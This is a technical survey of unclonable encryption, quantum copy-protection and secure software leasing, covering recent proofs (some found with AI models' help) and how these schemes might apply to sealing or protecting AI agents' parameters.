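An obvious way to hide one bit is to spread it over many qubits. Alice picks n random bits whose parity equals her message and encodes each on a qubit in the computational or Hadamard basis. As with certified deletion, an attacker who measures each qubit in the basis halfway between these two learns almost nothing about the parity when n is large. Cryptographers conjectured that every other attack on this scheme would also become useless as n grows.

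Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2025), in *The curious case of "XOR repetition" of monogamy-of-entanglement games*, disproved the conjecture with an attack that wins with probability cos²(π/8), about 85 percent, for every n. It uses a third basis for each qubit:

|0_Y⟩ = (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and |1_Y⟩ = (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2

From these they built an n-qubit state:

|ψ⟩ = (|0_Y⟩|0_Y⟩…|0_Y⟩ + e^(iπ/4) |1_Y⟩|1_Y⟩…|1_Y⟩)/√2

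For n = 1, |ψ⟩ is a state of the halfway basis, and for larger n it still behaves like a single qubit. Finding the parity of n qubits amounts to measuring a product of n operators, with Z for each qubit in the computational basis and X for each qubit in the Hadamard basis. Both operators swap |0_Y⟩ and |1_Y⟩, apart from a phase, so their product swaps the two halves of |ψ⟩ in the same way. Whatever bases Alice chose, one value of the parity has probability 0.854, and anyone who knows the bases can work out which.

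States of this kind can make up a complete measurement, so the cloner measures the ciphertext in a basis of such states and sends the result to Bob and Charlie. Once they learn the bases, both make the same calculation and give the same answer. The attack needs no entanglement between the attackers, and adding qubits doesn't weaken it. It does not break certified deletion, whose security proof covers every possible measurement.

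One natural fix is to keep secret which bits count towards the parity. Alice picks a random mask r, a string of n bits that selects a subset of the positions, and makes it part of the key. The Goldreich-Levin theorem shows that anyone who can predict the parity of a random subset noticeably better than chance can recover the entire string. If the theorem held for Bob and Charlie together, the search bound would give an unclonable bit. But the known proofs covered only independent masks. In the game both receive the same mask, and an attack may depend on that.

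Proofs that bound Bob's and Charlie's success rates separately also fail. Suppose the cloner tosses a coin to decide which of them gets the whole ciphertext, and the other guesses. Each is right with probability 3/4, although both are right only half the time. Botteron and colleagues call this "the curse of 3/4". They showed that for any scheme that always decrypts correctly, some attack brings the average of the two individual success rates to at least 3/4. Earlier versions of some papers had relied on bounding this average.

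### Partial solutions

Before 2025, security proofs for one-bit messages assumed an ideal random function or required keys that were quantum states. A quantum key defeats part of the purpose because Alice could not simply announce it to two people.

Bhattacharyya and Culf (2025), in *Uncloneable Encryption from Decoupling*, gave the first proof with an ordinary key and no computational assumptions. In their scheme, Alice chooses a completely random joint basis for n qubits. She encrypts 0 as a random state from the first half of the basis and 1 as a random state from the second half. The proof uses the monogamy of entanglement, the principle that a system strongly entangled with Bob's can be only weakly entangled with Charlie's. However, the bound on the attackers' advantage over 1/2 shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, so reducing it to one in a million would take roughly a million qubits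 per encrypted bit.

In March 2026, Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf proved in *The uncloneable bit exists* that the advantage for the same scheme shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(−n/8) up to a constant. This showed that an unclonable bit is possible in principle. But their proof requires a truly random basis for all n qubits, whereas the 2025 proof allowed a practical substitute. The time needed to encrypt and decrypt also grows exponentially with n.

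### The July 2026 scheme

In July 2026 two teams independently found a scheme that is both efficient and exponentially secure. They later combined their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026). The key is a random string of n Pauli operators, each I, X, Y or Z, excluding the string of all I's. Z stands for a measurement in the computational basis, X for one in the Hadamard basis and Y for one in the third basis above, each with outcomes +1 and −1. I means that the qubit plays no part. There are 4ⁿ − 1 possible keys, and each takes 2n bits to store.

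Alice chooses random outcomes of ±1 for the X, Y and Z positions, with a product of +1 to encrypt 0 and −1 to encrypt 1. She prepares each of these qubits in the state that gives its chosen outcome, and fills the I positions with random qubits. For example, if n = 3, the key is XIZ and the message is 1, the outcomes at positions 1 and 3 must differ. Alice therefore sends either |+⟩ and |1⟩ or |−⟩ and |0⟩ in those positions, with a random qubit between them. A reader with the key measures position 1 in the X basis and position 3 in the Z basis, multiplies the results and always gets −1.

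Averaged over Alice's random choices, the ciphertext for message m under key P is

ρ = (I + (−1)^m P)/2ⁿ

where I is now the identity on all n qubits. This is an even mixture of all the states for which measuring P gives (−1)^m, known as an eigenspace of P. The message therefore decides which of the key's two eigenspaces the ciphertext comes from. Encryption and decryption handle one qubit at a time, so no qubits have to interact.

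For every possible attack, with unlimited computing power, Ananth and colleagues proved that

Pr[Bob and Charlie are both right] ≤ ½ + ½ √(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

The bound is ½ + ½√(2/3) ≈ 0.908 with one qubit and about 0.5005 with 20. With 58 qubits, the advantage over ½ is below one in a billion. The bound is loose for small n. Botteron and colleagues report an exact optimum for a family that includes the three one-qubit keys X, Y and Z, and for those keys it is 0.789. There is little room for improvement when n is large, because Broadbent, Culf and Rochette had already shown that no scheme with n-qubit ciphertexts and perfect decryption can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

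The scheme differs from the broken parity scheme mainly in its number of keys. The proof works for any set of K non-identity Pauli strings and bounds the advantage by ½√(2ⁿ/K). The parity scheme uses only the 2ⁿ strings of X's and Z's, so its bound on the success probability is 1, which is trivial. An earlier proposal used only strings that pairwise anticommute, a property explained below. That leaves very few keys, and Botteron and colleagues showed that for any scheme of this type with K keys, such proofs cannot give a bound below ½ + 1/(2√K).

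### How the proof works

The proof keeps track of three numbers:

x = 2 Pr[Bob is right] − 1

y = 2 Pr[Charlie is right] − 1

d = 2 Pr[Bob and Charlie disagree]

Adding Bob's and Charlie's individual success rates counts every joint success twice and every case where only one is right once. Those last cases are exactly the ones where they disagree, so

Pr[both right] = ½ + (x + y − d)/4

Write this as ½ + t/2, where t = (x + y − d)/2. The proof has to show that t is tiny. The difference between x and y can't exceed d, because Bob can be right more often than Charlie only if they sometimes disagree. Now use the identity (x + y)² = (x − y)² + 4xy. The left side is (2t + d)² and the right side is at most d² + 4xy. If t is positive, this gives

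t² ≤ xy

The proof would be finished if the product xy were always tiny, but in the coin-toss attack x and y are both 1/2, so xy is 1/4. The proof therefore applies the same algebra to three operators, S_B, S_C and D, whose average values in any given attack are x, y and d. Unlike xy, the product of S_B and S_C is always small.

The reason is that swapping the order of two Pauli strings either leaves their product unchanged or flips its sign. On a single qubit, swapping any two different symbols among X, Y and Z flips the sign, as in XZ = −ZX. For longer strings, each position where the two strings have different symbols from X, Y and Z contributes one minus sign, so the strings anticommute (PQ = −QP) if the number of such positions is odd and commute (PQ = QP) if it is even. For example, XX and ZZ commute, while XI and ZZ anticommute. Every string except the all-I one commutes with exactly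 half of all strings and anticommutes with the other half.

S_B is an average over all keys of an operator that compares Bob's guess with the message, and S_C is the same average for Charlie. Their product is an average over all pairs of keys. Swapping the two Pauli strings in a pair introduces a plus or minus sign, and these signs are so evenly balanced that the terms almost cancel, leaving a product of size at most 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1). If all the strings commuted, every sign would be a plus and this argument would give no cancellation.

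The last difficulty is to get from the small product of operators to a small t, since the coin-toss attack shows that disagreement can't be ignored. The proof inserts a filter between S_B and S_C:

F = 2t/(2t + D)

The filter shrinks the parts of the attackers' state with a lot of disagreement and leaves those with little almost unchanged. If t is 0.001, for instance, a part in which Bob and Charlie always disagree becomes about 1,000 times smaller. This concentrates the argument on cases where they agree, the only ones they can win.

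The filter does not make the product larger. The filter is a weighted sum of terms, each made up of operations by Bob and operations by Charlie. Because Bob and Charlie act on separate systems, the proof can move Charlie's operations to the left end of the product and Bob's to the right end, where they cannot increase its size. With the filter in place, the algebra for numbers also works for operators and gives the stated bound, t² ≤ 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1).

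### The AI's part in the discovery

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the construction and the proof in conversations with Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, and also in separate conversations with Seyoon Ragavan of MIT, who worked alone. The humans chose the question, and Ananth and Sahai credit the model with the approach and the proof.

In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) says he asked a group of AI agents to pursue several approaches at once, and they eventually settled on Pauli strings. In the first few rounds they proved only that the attackers' success rate was at most some constant above 1/2, though the constant slowly improved. In these attempts they mostly used a standard method of searching for a proof by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Ragavan pushed the agents towards simpler bounds on the size of operators and commented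 on their progress. They found the complete proof in the sixth round and drafted the paper, which he then reorganised and explained more fully.

The two versions differ mainly in how they bound the product of S_B and S_C. Ragavan's uses the commutation signs, while Ananth and Sahai's uses the fact that different Pauli strings are orthogonal. The combined paper contains both arguments. OpenAI models also wrote a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It covers the claims about correct decryption and security but not the claim of efficiency, which is easy to see because the scheme takes a number of steps proportional to n.

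### Back to the simplest states

In August 2026, another proof found by AI showed that the random-mask idea could work after all. Coladangelo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Ultra the two July papers and asked whether a scheme using only the four banknote states could be secure. It returned a correct proof. They then asked for a proof along the lines of the Goldreich-Levin theorem, and it produced one. They call the result "quite magical" and say they spent considerable time working out why it holds.

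The theorem is that if Bob and Charlie, given the same mask, can both predict the masked parity with probability ½ + Δ/2, then they can both recover the whole string with probability at least Δ⁴. Any scheme that is secure in the search game can therefore be turned into an unclonable bit. *Non-Local Search-to-Decision over F2, and More* (Ananth, 2026), posted a day later, independently proves a similar theorem with a weaker bound. Its proof does not give an efficient way to turn an attack that predicts the parity into one that recovers the string. This matters when a scheme's security rests on limits to the attackers' computing power.

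The key in the resulting scheme consists of random bases and a mask r. To encrypt a bit b, Alice picks a random string m, encodes it in those bases and sends it with b ⊕ (r·m), where r·m is the parity of the bits of m that the mask selects. If m = 1011 and r = 0110, the mask selects the second and third bits of m, 0 and 1, so r·m = 1 and Alice sends the opposite of b along with the encoded string.

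The table compares this scheme with the failed parity scheme and the Pauli scheme. The first column of results gives the success rate of the best attack, and the other two give proved upper limits.

| Qubits | Parity of all bits | Parity of a secret subset | Pauli key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.981 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.5005 |
| 100 | 0.854 | 0.510 | 0.5 + 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

According to the proof, the secret-subset scheme needs 506 qubits to reduce the advantage to below one in a billion. Numerical evidence suggests that about 127 would be enough.

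### Longer messages and repeated use

Encrypting a long message one bit at a time is not secure, even if the encryption of each bit is perfectly unclonable. Suppose the attackers choose the messages 00 and 11. The cloner gives the first bit's ciphertext to Bob and the second bit's to Charlie. Once they receive the keys, each decrypts one bit, which is enough to tell which message Alice sent.

The whole message therefore has to be scrambled together. Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026) showed how to do this without computational assumptions in *Statistically secure uncloneable encryption of arbitrary messages*. Alice encodes an m-bit message in m qubits, adds random qubits for a total of n, and applies a random Clifford operation to all of them. Clifford operations turn Pauli strings into other Pauli strings, and quantum computers can perform them efficiently. The attackers' advantage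 in telling two messages apart is at most 1/(2√d), where d = 2^(n−m+1). This bound depends only on the number of extra qubits, so 57 of them keep the advantage below one in a billion for a message of any length. Unlike the one-bit schemes, this one requires operations that entangle the qubits.

All these schemes use a fresh key for each message. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a scheme with a reusable key can be secure only against attackers with limited computing power. Ragavan built a reusable-key scheme for long messages by combining the one-bit scheme with an existing general method. Its security requires that short keys can generate quantum states that no efficient test can tell from random ones, which he considers a mild assumption.

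Two papers from October 2026 relax the requirements on Alice's equipment. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* lets Alice use only a classical computer and delegate the encryption to a quantum computer by exchanging classical messages with it. This version's security depends on the hardness of LWE. *Flexible rigidity* gives a device-independent version, whose security doesn't require trusting the inner workings of the quantum hardware.

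### Sealing an agent

An agent's parameters and memory are a long string of bits, so Alice can encrypt a stopped agent this way. Suppose she sends it to another company through a courier who doesn't have the key. The courier may try to keep something that would reveal the agent if the key leaked later. With the Clifford scheme and 57 extra qubits, the chance that the courier and the recipient could both recover a random million-bit file is less than one in 500 million. This holds however much computing power the courier has, and the courier doesn't have to cooperate or prove anything. Certified deletion would require the courier to destroy the ciphertext, leaving nothing to deliver.

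The same property would help protect a backup. Two agents planning a merger might each leave an encrypted copy of itself with a custodian, to restore if the merger fails, while someone else holds the keys. The custodian could not turn one encrypted backup into two that could both be decrypted. It could still give the backup to the wrong party, because the encryption limits how many separated parties can read the message but does not control which one can.

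The protection ends when someone who has the ciphertext also gets the key, since decryption produces an ordinary file that the reader can copy and share. Bob and Charlie are not allowed to communicate in the game, but two real hosts could share the decrypted agent. The encryption also doesn't restrict Alice, so an agent that encrypts itself could still keep an unencrypted copy.

A sealed agent also can't do anything until its host decrypts it, and the host can then copy it. But the unclonable bit supplies an ingredient that some designs for copy-protected programs previously had to assume. Those designs aim to let a host run a program without ever obtaining a copyable version of it.

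## Programs that run but cannot be duplicated

Copy-protection encodes a program as a quantum state that can run on any input but cannot be turned into two working programs. The host never receives a classical version of the program, so it has no file to copy. Scott Aaronson presented the idea in 2009 in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*. One of his examples was a program that checks passwords. A customer could use it to test any password, but could not extract the correct one or make a second program that recognises it.

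The definition treats a program as a function f that gives one answer f(x) for each input x. A vendor prepares a quantum state ρ_f from a description of f, and a customer uses ρ_f to compute f(x) for any x. A pirate buys k of these states and tries to turn them into k + r programs for other people, whom Aaronson calls freeloaders. The pirate can always hand out the k genuine programs along with r fakes that guess at random. If the answers are yes or no, k + r/2 programs will be right on average. Ideally, no efficient pirate can do much better.

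### The anti-piracy game

Later work mostly uses the splitting game from unclonable encryption, with a program in place of the ciphertext. The vendor picks a function at random from a known family and gives the pirate a protected program for it, which the pirate splits between two freeloaders, Bob and Charlie. Each then receives a test input instead of a key, and the pirate wins if both give the right answer. A scheme is secure if no efficient pirate can win with probability more than negligibly above Charlie's chance of guessing correctly without the program. That chance is 1/2 if the test is to decrypt one bit, and practically zero if it is to produce a random-looking 128-bit string.

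Defining a "working program" is harder than it looks. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, give several examples of definitions that fail. Suppose f signs messages, and each message has many valid signatures. A pirated program that produces different valid signatures from f is just as useful as the original, so the test has to accept any valid signature. Entanglement causes a subtler problem. Let P be a working program and D a dummy that always gives wrong answers, and suppose the pirate produces the state

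√(1/3) |P⟩|P⟩ + √(2/3) |D⟩|D⟩

Each half gives the right answer a third of the time, so a rule that counts only programs with a success rate above one half would not count this as piracy, even though the pirate has made two perfect copies with probability 1/3. Aaronson and colleagues solve this by measuring the success rate itself. This measurement turns the state above into either two good programs or two dummies, and repeating the measurement gives the same result.

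If the test inputs are predictable, the pirate can run the program on them in advance and give both freeloaders the answers. Random inputs are useless for testing a checker of 128-bit passwords, because "no" is almost always the right answer. A sensible test gives both freeloaders the correct password half the time and the same random string the other half.

Some situations require testing both copies on the same input. A television company that broadcasts an encrypted match sends every subscriber the same ciphertext, so it needs a guarantee that two pirated keys cannot both decrypt it. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026) proved in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* that security against independently chosen ciphertexts does not provide this guarantee, although many cryptographers had believed it would.

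### Learnable functions and unlimited computing power

No scheme can protect a learnable function, meaning one that a user can reconstruct efficiently from its outputs on chosen inputs. For example, a function might compute the parity of a secret subset of its 1,000 input bits. If a pirate enters a string with a single 1 in the first position, the output shows whether that position belongs to the subset. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole subset, and the pirate can then write an ordinary program that computes the same function. By the gentle measurement lemma, all 1,000 runs leave a reliable quantum program almost undamaged.

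Copy-protection differs from obfuscation, which is meant to make a program's code no more useful than its answers. A learnable function is trivial to obfuscate but impossible to copy-protect, because its answers are enough to reconstruct it.

A pirate with unlimited computing power can break every scheme. The vendor can make a program more reliable by bundling k copies of its state and having the customer take a majority vote, which makes errors exponentially rarer as k grows. The pirate can then use gentle measurement to read out the answers one at a time until the whole table of inputs and outputs is recorded. For 20-bit inputs and an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, reading all of the roughly one million answers shifts the probabilities of later measurements by at most about one in 10,000. An ordinary computer could do this, so a program with so few inputs is learnable in practice. For 256-bit inputs,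 the table has about 10⁷⁷ entries, too many to read in practice.

Aaronson's formal proof instead starts from the fact that programs for different functions must give different answers on some input, so their states cannot be too similar. If the pirate has enough copies, the combined states of those copies are almost orthogonal for different functions. Some measurement can then identify the function, though it may take exponentially long to carry out.

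Copy-protection therefore cannot offer everlasting security. Someone who still holds a protected program when its underlying assumptions fail can copy it then.

Bundling also lets a customer with k copies give half of them to a friend, leaving both with slightly less reliable programs. Aaronson compared this to "donating a kidney" and left open whether vendors could avoid it.

### Unlearnable functions that nobody can protect

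Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, constructed functions that are unlearnable but still impossible to protect. Anyone who holds a quantum program for one of these functions, which they call "de-quantumizable", can efficiently turn it into an ordinary classical program. This ruled out the possibility, which seemed open in 2009, that a function's learnability was the only obstacle to protecting it against efficient pirates.

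The construction needs two tools. One is quantum fully homomorphic encryption, which can run quantum programs on encrypted data. The other is a locked program L, which releases the secret decryption key only if it receives an encryption of a certain random string b. L is obfuscated, so nobody can read the key out of its code. The function itself has three rules:

- On the all-zeros input, it gives an encryption of another random string, a, together with L.
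- On the input a, it gives b.
- On every other input, it gives zeros.

Someone who can only query the program cannot recover a, b or the secret key. The all-zeros input returns an encryption of a, which cannot be decrypted without the secret key. L outputs that key only when given an encryption of b, and getting b requires entering a.

A pirate who holds the program can get around this. The pirate first runs it on the all-zeros input and receives the encryption of a. The pirate then runs the quantum program inside the homomorphic encryption, with the encrypted a as its input. The program turns a into b, so the result is an encryption of b. The pirate gives this to L, receives the secret key, and decrypts a and b. These values are enough to write the entire function as an ordinary circuit.

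The attack runs the program only twice, so no scheme that lets a user run a program twice can protect these functions. It leaves the original state almost undamaged, so it also defeats some goals weaker than copy-protection.

The result assumes that LWE is hard for quantum computers and that a suitable form of quantum fully homomorphic encryption exists. Known versions of that encryption rely on lattice problems and on "circular security", the assumption that a scheme stays secure even when it is used to encrypt its own secret key. The functions are contrived, but they rule out any theorem that every unlearnable function can be copy-protected, so positive results must either rely on idealised assumptions or cover narrower classes of functions.

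### Protection with a black box

Aaronson's original theorem assumed an idealised quantum black box, available to vendors, customers and pirates alike, that prepares protected programs and runs them. With this box, a vendor can protect any unlearnable function, because any successful pirate would provide an efficient way to learn the function from its outputs alone. The proof ruled out only pirates who more than double the number of programs.

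In 2020, Aaronson and colleagues replaced the quantum box with two classical ones. They used a random function H to split each answer, f(x), into two pieces. One box gives H(x) to anyone who presents a signature on the bit 0. The other gives f(x) ⊕ H(x) to anyone who presents a signature on the bit 1. XORing the two pieces gives f(x). The customer holds a quantum token that can produce a signature on either bit but not on both.

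The customer uses the token to produce a superposition of all valid signatures on 0 and feeds it into the first box without measuring it. The box returns the same H(x) for every valid signature, so reading H(x) does not disturb the superposition. The customer then reverses the computation to restore the token, and does the same with signatures on 1.

To see why a pirate fails, suppose Bob's program never uses the second box. Bob then sees only random values of H, so he could answer correctly only if someone had learned f. Bob must therefore use the second box, and by the same reasoning Charlie must use the first. Anyone who intercepted their queries would obtain signatures on both bits from a single token, which is impossible. Most of the proof shows that this argument still holds when Bob and Charlie share entanglement.

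Ananth and La Placa's attack does not apply here because it runs the program under encryption, which requires the program's code, and a black box accepts only unencrypted queries. In practice the vendor would have to replace the boxes with obfuscated programs, which the theorem does not cover. Aaronson and colleagues conjecture that the scheme would remain secure for programs that can carry a watermark, a mark that nobody can remove without ruining the program. Ananth and La Placa's functions cannot carry one, because anyone who holds the code can recover the original program.

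### Coset states

Constructions in the plain model rely on coset states. Each one starts from a subspace A, a set of n-bit strings that contains the XOR of any two of its members. For two strings a and t, write a·t for the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. The coset state for A with shifts s and t is

|A_{s,t}⟩ = (1/√|A|) Σ (−1)^(a·t) |a ⊕ s⟩

where the sum runs over all a in A, and |A| is the number of strings in A. The string s shifts every member of A, and t sets the signs.

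For example, take four qubits, A = {0000, 1000, 0110, 1110}, s = 0101 and t = 1010. The state is

½ (|0101⟩ − |1101⟩ − |0011⟩ + |1011⟩)

Measuring it in the computational basis gives one of the four strings in this sum, which make up the first list. Measuring it in the Hadamard basis gives a string from a second list: 1010, 1011, 1100 or 1101. These are the members of A^⊥ (the strings v with a·v = 0 for every a in A), each shifted by t. The holder can get a string from either list, but making one measurement destroys the superposition needed for the other. In a scheme with 200 qubits, each list would contain 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random guess would almost certainly fail.

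The vendor publishes an obfuscated program that checks whether a string belongs to a given list. The holder can run it on the whole superposition. Every string in the state is on the first list, so the answer is always "yes" and reading it does not change the state. The holder can then switch every qubit to the other basis and check the second list in the same way. Because neither check changes the state, the holder can use it as a pass repeatedly.

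The check must not reveal A, since anyone who knew A, s and t could make more copies. The proof in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) replaces each check with one that accepts a much larger set containing the real list. With 200 qubits, the larger set would have 2¹⁵⁰ strings. If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is secure, an efficient pirate cannot tell the two versions apart, so the real check helps the pirate no more than the looser one, which leaves most of A hidden.

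Çakan and Goyal then put the protected function f behind this check. Their obfuscated program contains f and the key of a pseudorandom function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The user enters x, a string w and a list number. The program returns f(x) ⊕ F(x) if w is on the first list, F(x) if w is on the second, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose f(x) = 1011 and F(x) = 0110. A user runs the program on the coset state and reads 1101, then restores the state, switches bases, runs the program again and reads 0110. XORing the two readings gives f(x) = 1011. Both readings are certain, so the user can evaluate any number of inputs with one state, without bundling.

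A state made of unentangled qubits would not work here, because anyone who can test such a state can learn it one qubit at a time, as the forger did when Wiesner's bank returned rejected notes. Running a program and checking its answers is such a test. Behera and colleagues point out that the states in the July 2026 encryption proofs have this weakness and so cannot protect programs.

### Puncturable functions

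A function is puncturable if its owner can share a program that computes it on every input except one, without helping anyone find the missing output. Some pseudorandom functions are puncturable. A key punctured at x* computes F everywhere else, yet F(x*) still looks random to someone who holds the punctured key. The parity function described above is not puncturable, because f(x) = f(y) ⊕ f(x ⊕ y) for any y, so two other outputs reveal the missing one.

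Ananth and Behera built a general method on this property in *A Modular Approach to Unclonable Cryptography*, using a tool they call unclonable puncturable obfuscation. The pirate receives a quantum state that encodes either the full function or a version punctured at the test inputs, and splits it between Bob and Charlie. Bob and Charlie then receive those inputs and must both say which version was encoded. If they cannot both do so, splitting the real program is no more useful than splitting one with the tested answers missing. Ananth and Behera showed that this tool protects pseudorandom functions and any signature scheme whose signing key the owner can puncture at two messages.

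Decryption keys provide a simple example of how such a proof works. In a scheme by Kitagawa and Yamakawa that Behera and colleagues analyse, the decryption key is a coset state and the public key is its obfuscated membership checks. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks a random bit r and publishes as the ciphertext an obfuscated program that outputs m ⊕ r when given a string on the first list and r when given a string on the second. The holder of the coset state gets both values in turn and XORs them to recover m.

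The proof replaces the ciphertext with another that behaves identically, so iO hides the switch. The proof uses a string u from A and a string v from A^⊥. Then v·w has the same value for every w on the first list, and u·w′ has the same value for every w′ on the second. In the four-qubit example, with u = 1000 and v = 0111, every string on the first list has an even number of 1s among its last three bits, and every string on the second list begins with 1. The new ciphertext program can therefore compute its replies from the string the user enters instead of storing them.

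After the switch, the message equals the XOR of these two parities, (v·s) ⊕ (u·t), apart from a random bit that the proof can account for. If Bob and Charlie can both decrypt, they can both work out this XOR. Behera and colleagues proved that for n qubits the probability of this is at most

½ + ½ √(2ⁿ/((2ⁿ − 1)(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)))

With 60 qubits, the advantage over 1/2 is below one in a billion. Finding the XOR amounts to measuring a Pauli string determined by u and v, so the argument behind the July 2026 encryption scheme applies. The formula is the earlier bound ½√(2ⁿ/K), where K is now the number of possible pairs of u and v. Behera and colleagues found the proof with help from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

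This bound holds against unlimited computing power only if nobody has the membership checks. Decryption requires them, so the scheme is secure only against pirates with limited computing power. Its security also depends on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

### Constructions without special conjectures

Ananth and Behera's construction depended on iO, LWE and a new conjecture about how well two entangled parties can predict related parities. Two papers at EUROCRYPT 2026 protected all puncturable functions without such a conjecture, but only when Bob and Charlie receive independent test inputs. Earlier proofs had to extract whole strings from Bob's and Charlie's states. Extracting a string from Bob's state could ruin Charlie's, and the methods for avoiding this failed when both received the same input. Behera and colleagues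 don't need to extract anything, because the new bound concerns a single bit that Bob and Charlie each already output.

In August 2026 they proved security for identical and correlated test inputs, assuming iO and the hardness of LWE. Their theorem covers all puncturable functions, password checkers, which Aaronson had singled out in 2009, and programs that accept an input x when some computation on x gives a secret value. The guarantee holds even if Bob and Charlie can query the function after the split on any inputs except the tested ones.

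Ananth and Behera also proposed a second route, which combines unclonable encryption with quantum state obfuscation, an extension of iO to programs that are partly quantum states. The encryption makes the program unclonable, and the obfuscation lets the user run it without seeing inside. The July 2026 proofs provide unclonable encryption with no assumptions, but this route needs a version that stays secure when some information leaks. It also still needs quantum state obfuscation. For now, the coset-state route rests on better-understood assumptions.

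The definitions are still unsettled. For decryption keys alone, Behera and colleagues found at least seven competing notions of security, none of which was known to imply all the others. Surprisingly, when the ciphertexts are independent, a scheme can prevent the two freeloaders from both telling which of two chosen messages their ciphertexts contain, yet fail to prevent them from both recovering long random messages in full. For ordinary encryption, the first guarantee implies the second. Behera and colleagues propose a definition that implies all seven and describe it as progress towards a standard.

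### Issuing many copies

The games so far give the pirate one protected program, but a software company sells thousands. If two customers hold identical coset states, one can measure in the computational basis and the other in the Hadamard basis. Together they have a string from each list, and these two strings unlock the program forever and can be copied by anyone. Çakan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More*, say that two cooperating customers can turn protected software into an ordinary classical string in most existing schemes.

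A vendor can prepare a fresh quantum state for each customer's program, and some schemes remain secure when customers pool these programs. Security for identical copies is a stronger requirement. Given t copies of the same state, no efficient pirate should be able to produce t + 1 working programs. Çakan and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions to build the first decryption keys that meet this requirement.

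*Less is More* (Ananth and Goldin, 2025) shows how to convert a scheme that withstands pooling of independent copies into one that is secure when all copies are identical. The conversion works for any kind of function and assumes only pseudorandom functions that resist quantum computers. The vendor prepares a superposition of 2ⁿ independently generated programs, each with its own label and a random phase. Ananth and Goldin proved that t copies of this state reveal no more than t independent programs would, up to an error of about t²/2ⁿ. For a thousand copies and n = 64, the error is less than one in ten trillion.

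An agent that runs on a hundred machines at once would need this kind of security, because otherwise two of its hosts could combine their states and extract a version they could copy without limit.

### Which class an agent belongs to

The theorems apply well to some parts of an agent, such as the keys it may hold to decrypt its messages or sign its payments and contracts. A vendor could issue such a key as a protected program that the agent's host could use but not duplicate. A copy of the rest of the agent would then be unable to sign or to read the agent's messages.

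No theorem covers a general-purpose agent. An agent would count as puncturable only if one answer could be removed from it and the resulting version didn't help anyone find that answer. But an agent's answers are closely connected. Someone could try to recover the missing answer by rephrasing the question, breaking it into steps, or asking the agent to review a draft. Çakan and Goyal allow the owner to remove every input related to the test, which works for functions where few inputs are related. For an agent that reasons about the world, this might mean removing most of what it can do.

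Another difficulty is that Çakan and Goyal's theorem requires every test input to be unlikely, but many of the questions people ask an agent are predictable. A pirate could record the agent's answers to the million most common questions and distribute them. An imitation that negotiates almost as well as the original and pursues the same goals might also count as a copy, even if its answers differ, and a test of exact answers would miss it. If people can build such an imitation from the agent's answers alone, as experiments on real models partly suggest, the agent is close to learnable and no quantum encoding can protect it.

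An agent's memory also changes as it works, but a protected program computes a fixed function, so each input would have to include the memory and each output the updated memory. The outputs are ordinary data, so the host could copy the memory after every step. The host would still lack a second copy of the program to run on that memory, but anyone who had the memory and could imitate the program could run a second agent.

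Even perfect copy-protection would stop only the customer from making copies, since the vendor can always encode the same program again. In a merger, it would be useful only if someone other than the agent had prepared the quantum program and both sides trusted that party to have destroyed the original.

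## Programs that can be run, returned and proved deleted

Copy-protection stops a customer from turning one program into two, but the customer keeps the first one for good. An owner who only wants to lend a program also needs to know that the borrower can't go on using it. Secure software leasing gives this weaker guarantee: after returning a quantum program, the user can no longer run it. Ananth and La Placa proposed it in 2020, and a scheme consists of four algorithms:

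- Gen creates a secret key for the lessor, who owns the program.
- Lessor turns an ordinary program C into a quantum state ρ_C.
- Run lets the user compute C(x) from ρ_C for any input x.
- Check uses the secret key to test whether a returned state is a genuine leased program.

Finite-term security applies when the lease ends. It requires that no efficient user can return a state that Check accepts while keeping another from which Run still computes C. This suits beta tests and subscriptions, such as a monthly pass to a library of games. Infinite-term security applies when the user never returns anything, and it requires that no efficient user can produce two states that both work with Run.

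Both definitions test the pirated program only with Run, the official procedure for running it. Ananth and La Placa justify this with the example of Microsoft Office. Pirated copies cost Microsoft money mainly when they run on Windows, so it is enough for Windows to reject them. But if the official Run starts by checking a mark of authenticity, a pirate can write a version that skips the check. This gap is serious for agents, because someone who restarts a stolen agent doesn't need the official software.

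Even this weak form of leasing is impossible for the contrived functions that rule out general copy-protection. Ananth and La Placa's construction covers programs, the simplest being a password checker, that compute something from the input and answer yes only if the result equals a secret value. They found that ordinary obfuscation was not enough, because a pirate can obfuscate the leased program again, return the original and keep the new version.

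### Leasing a password checker without assumptions

Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions*, leased the same kind of program with no computational assumptions, and allowed the pirate to run the stolen version in any way. They used quantum authentication, which locks a quantum state with a secret key so that anyone with the key can detect tampering. Alice, the lessor, locks a fixed state using the password p as the key. Bob tests a guess by using it as the key to check the state. The check passes for the right password and almost always fails for a wrong one. If Bob later returns a state that passes Alice's check, whatever he kept contains almost no information about p.

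This doesn't contradict the argument that unlimited computing power breaks any protected program, because that argument applies only when the pirate has many copies of the program or when its answers are so reliable that the pirate can read all of them without damaging the state. Alice gives Bob one copy, and it makes occasional mistakes. For a 20-bit password, the average error is on the order of one in a million, and there are about a million passwords to try. Each test damages the state slightly, and the damage ruins the program before Bob can finish. The drawback is that every leased program accepts a few wrong passwords.

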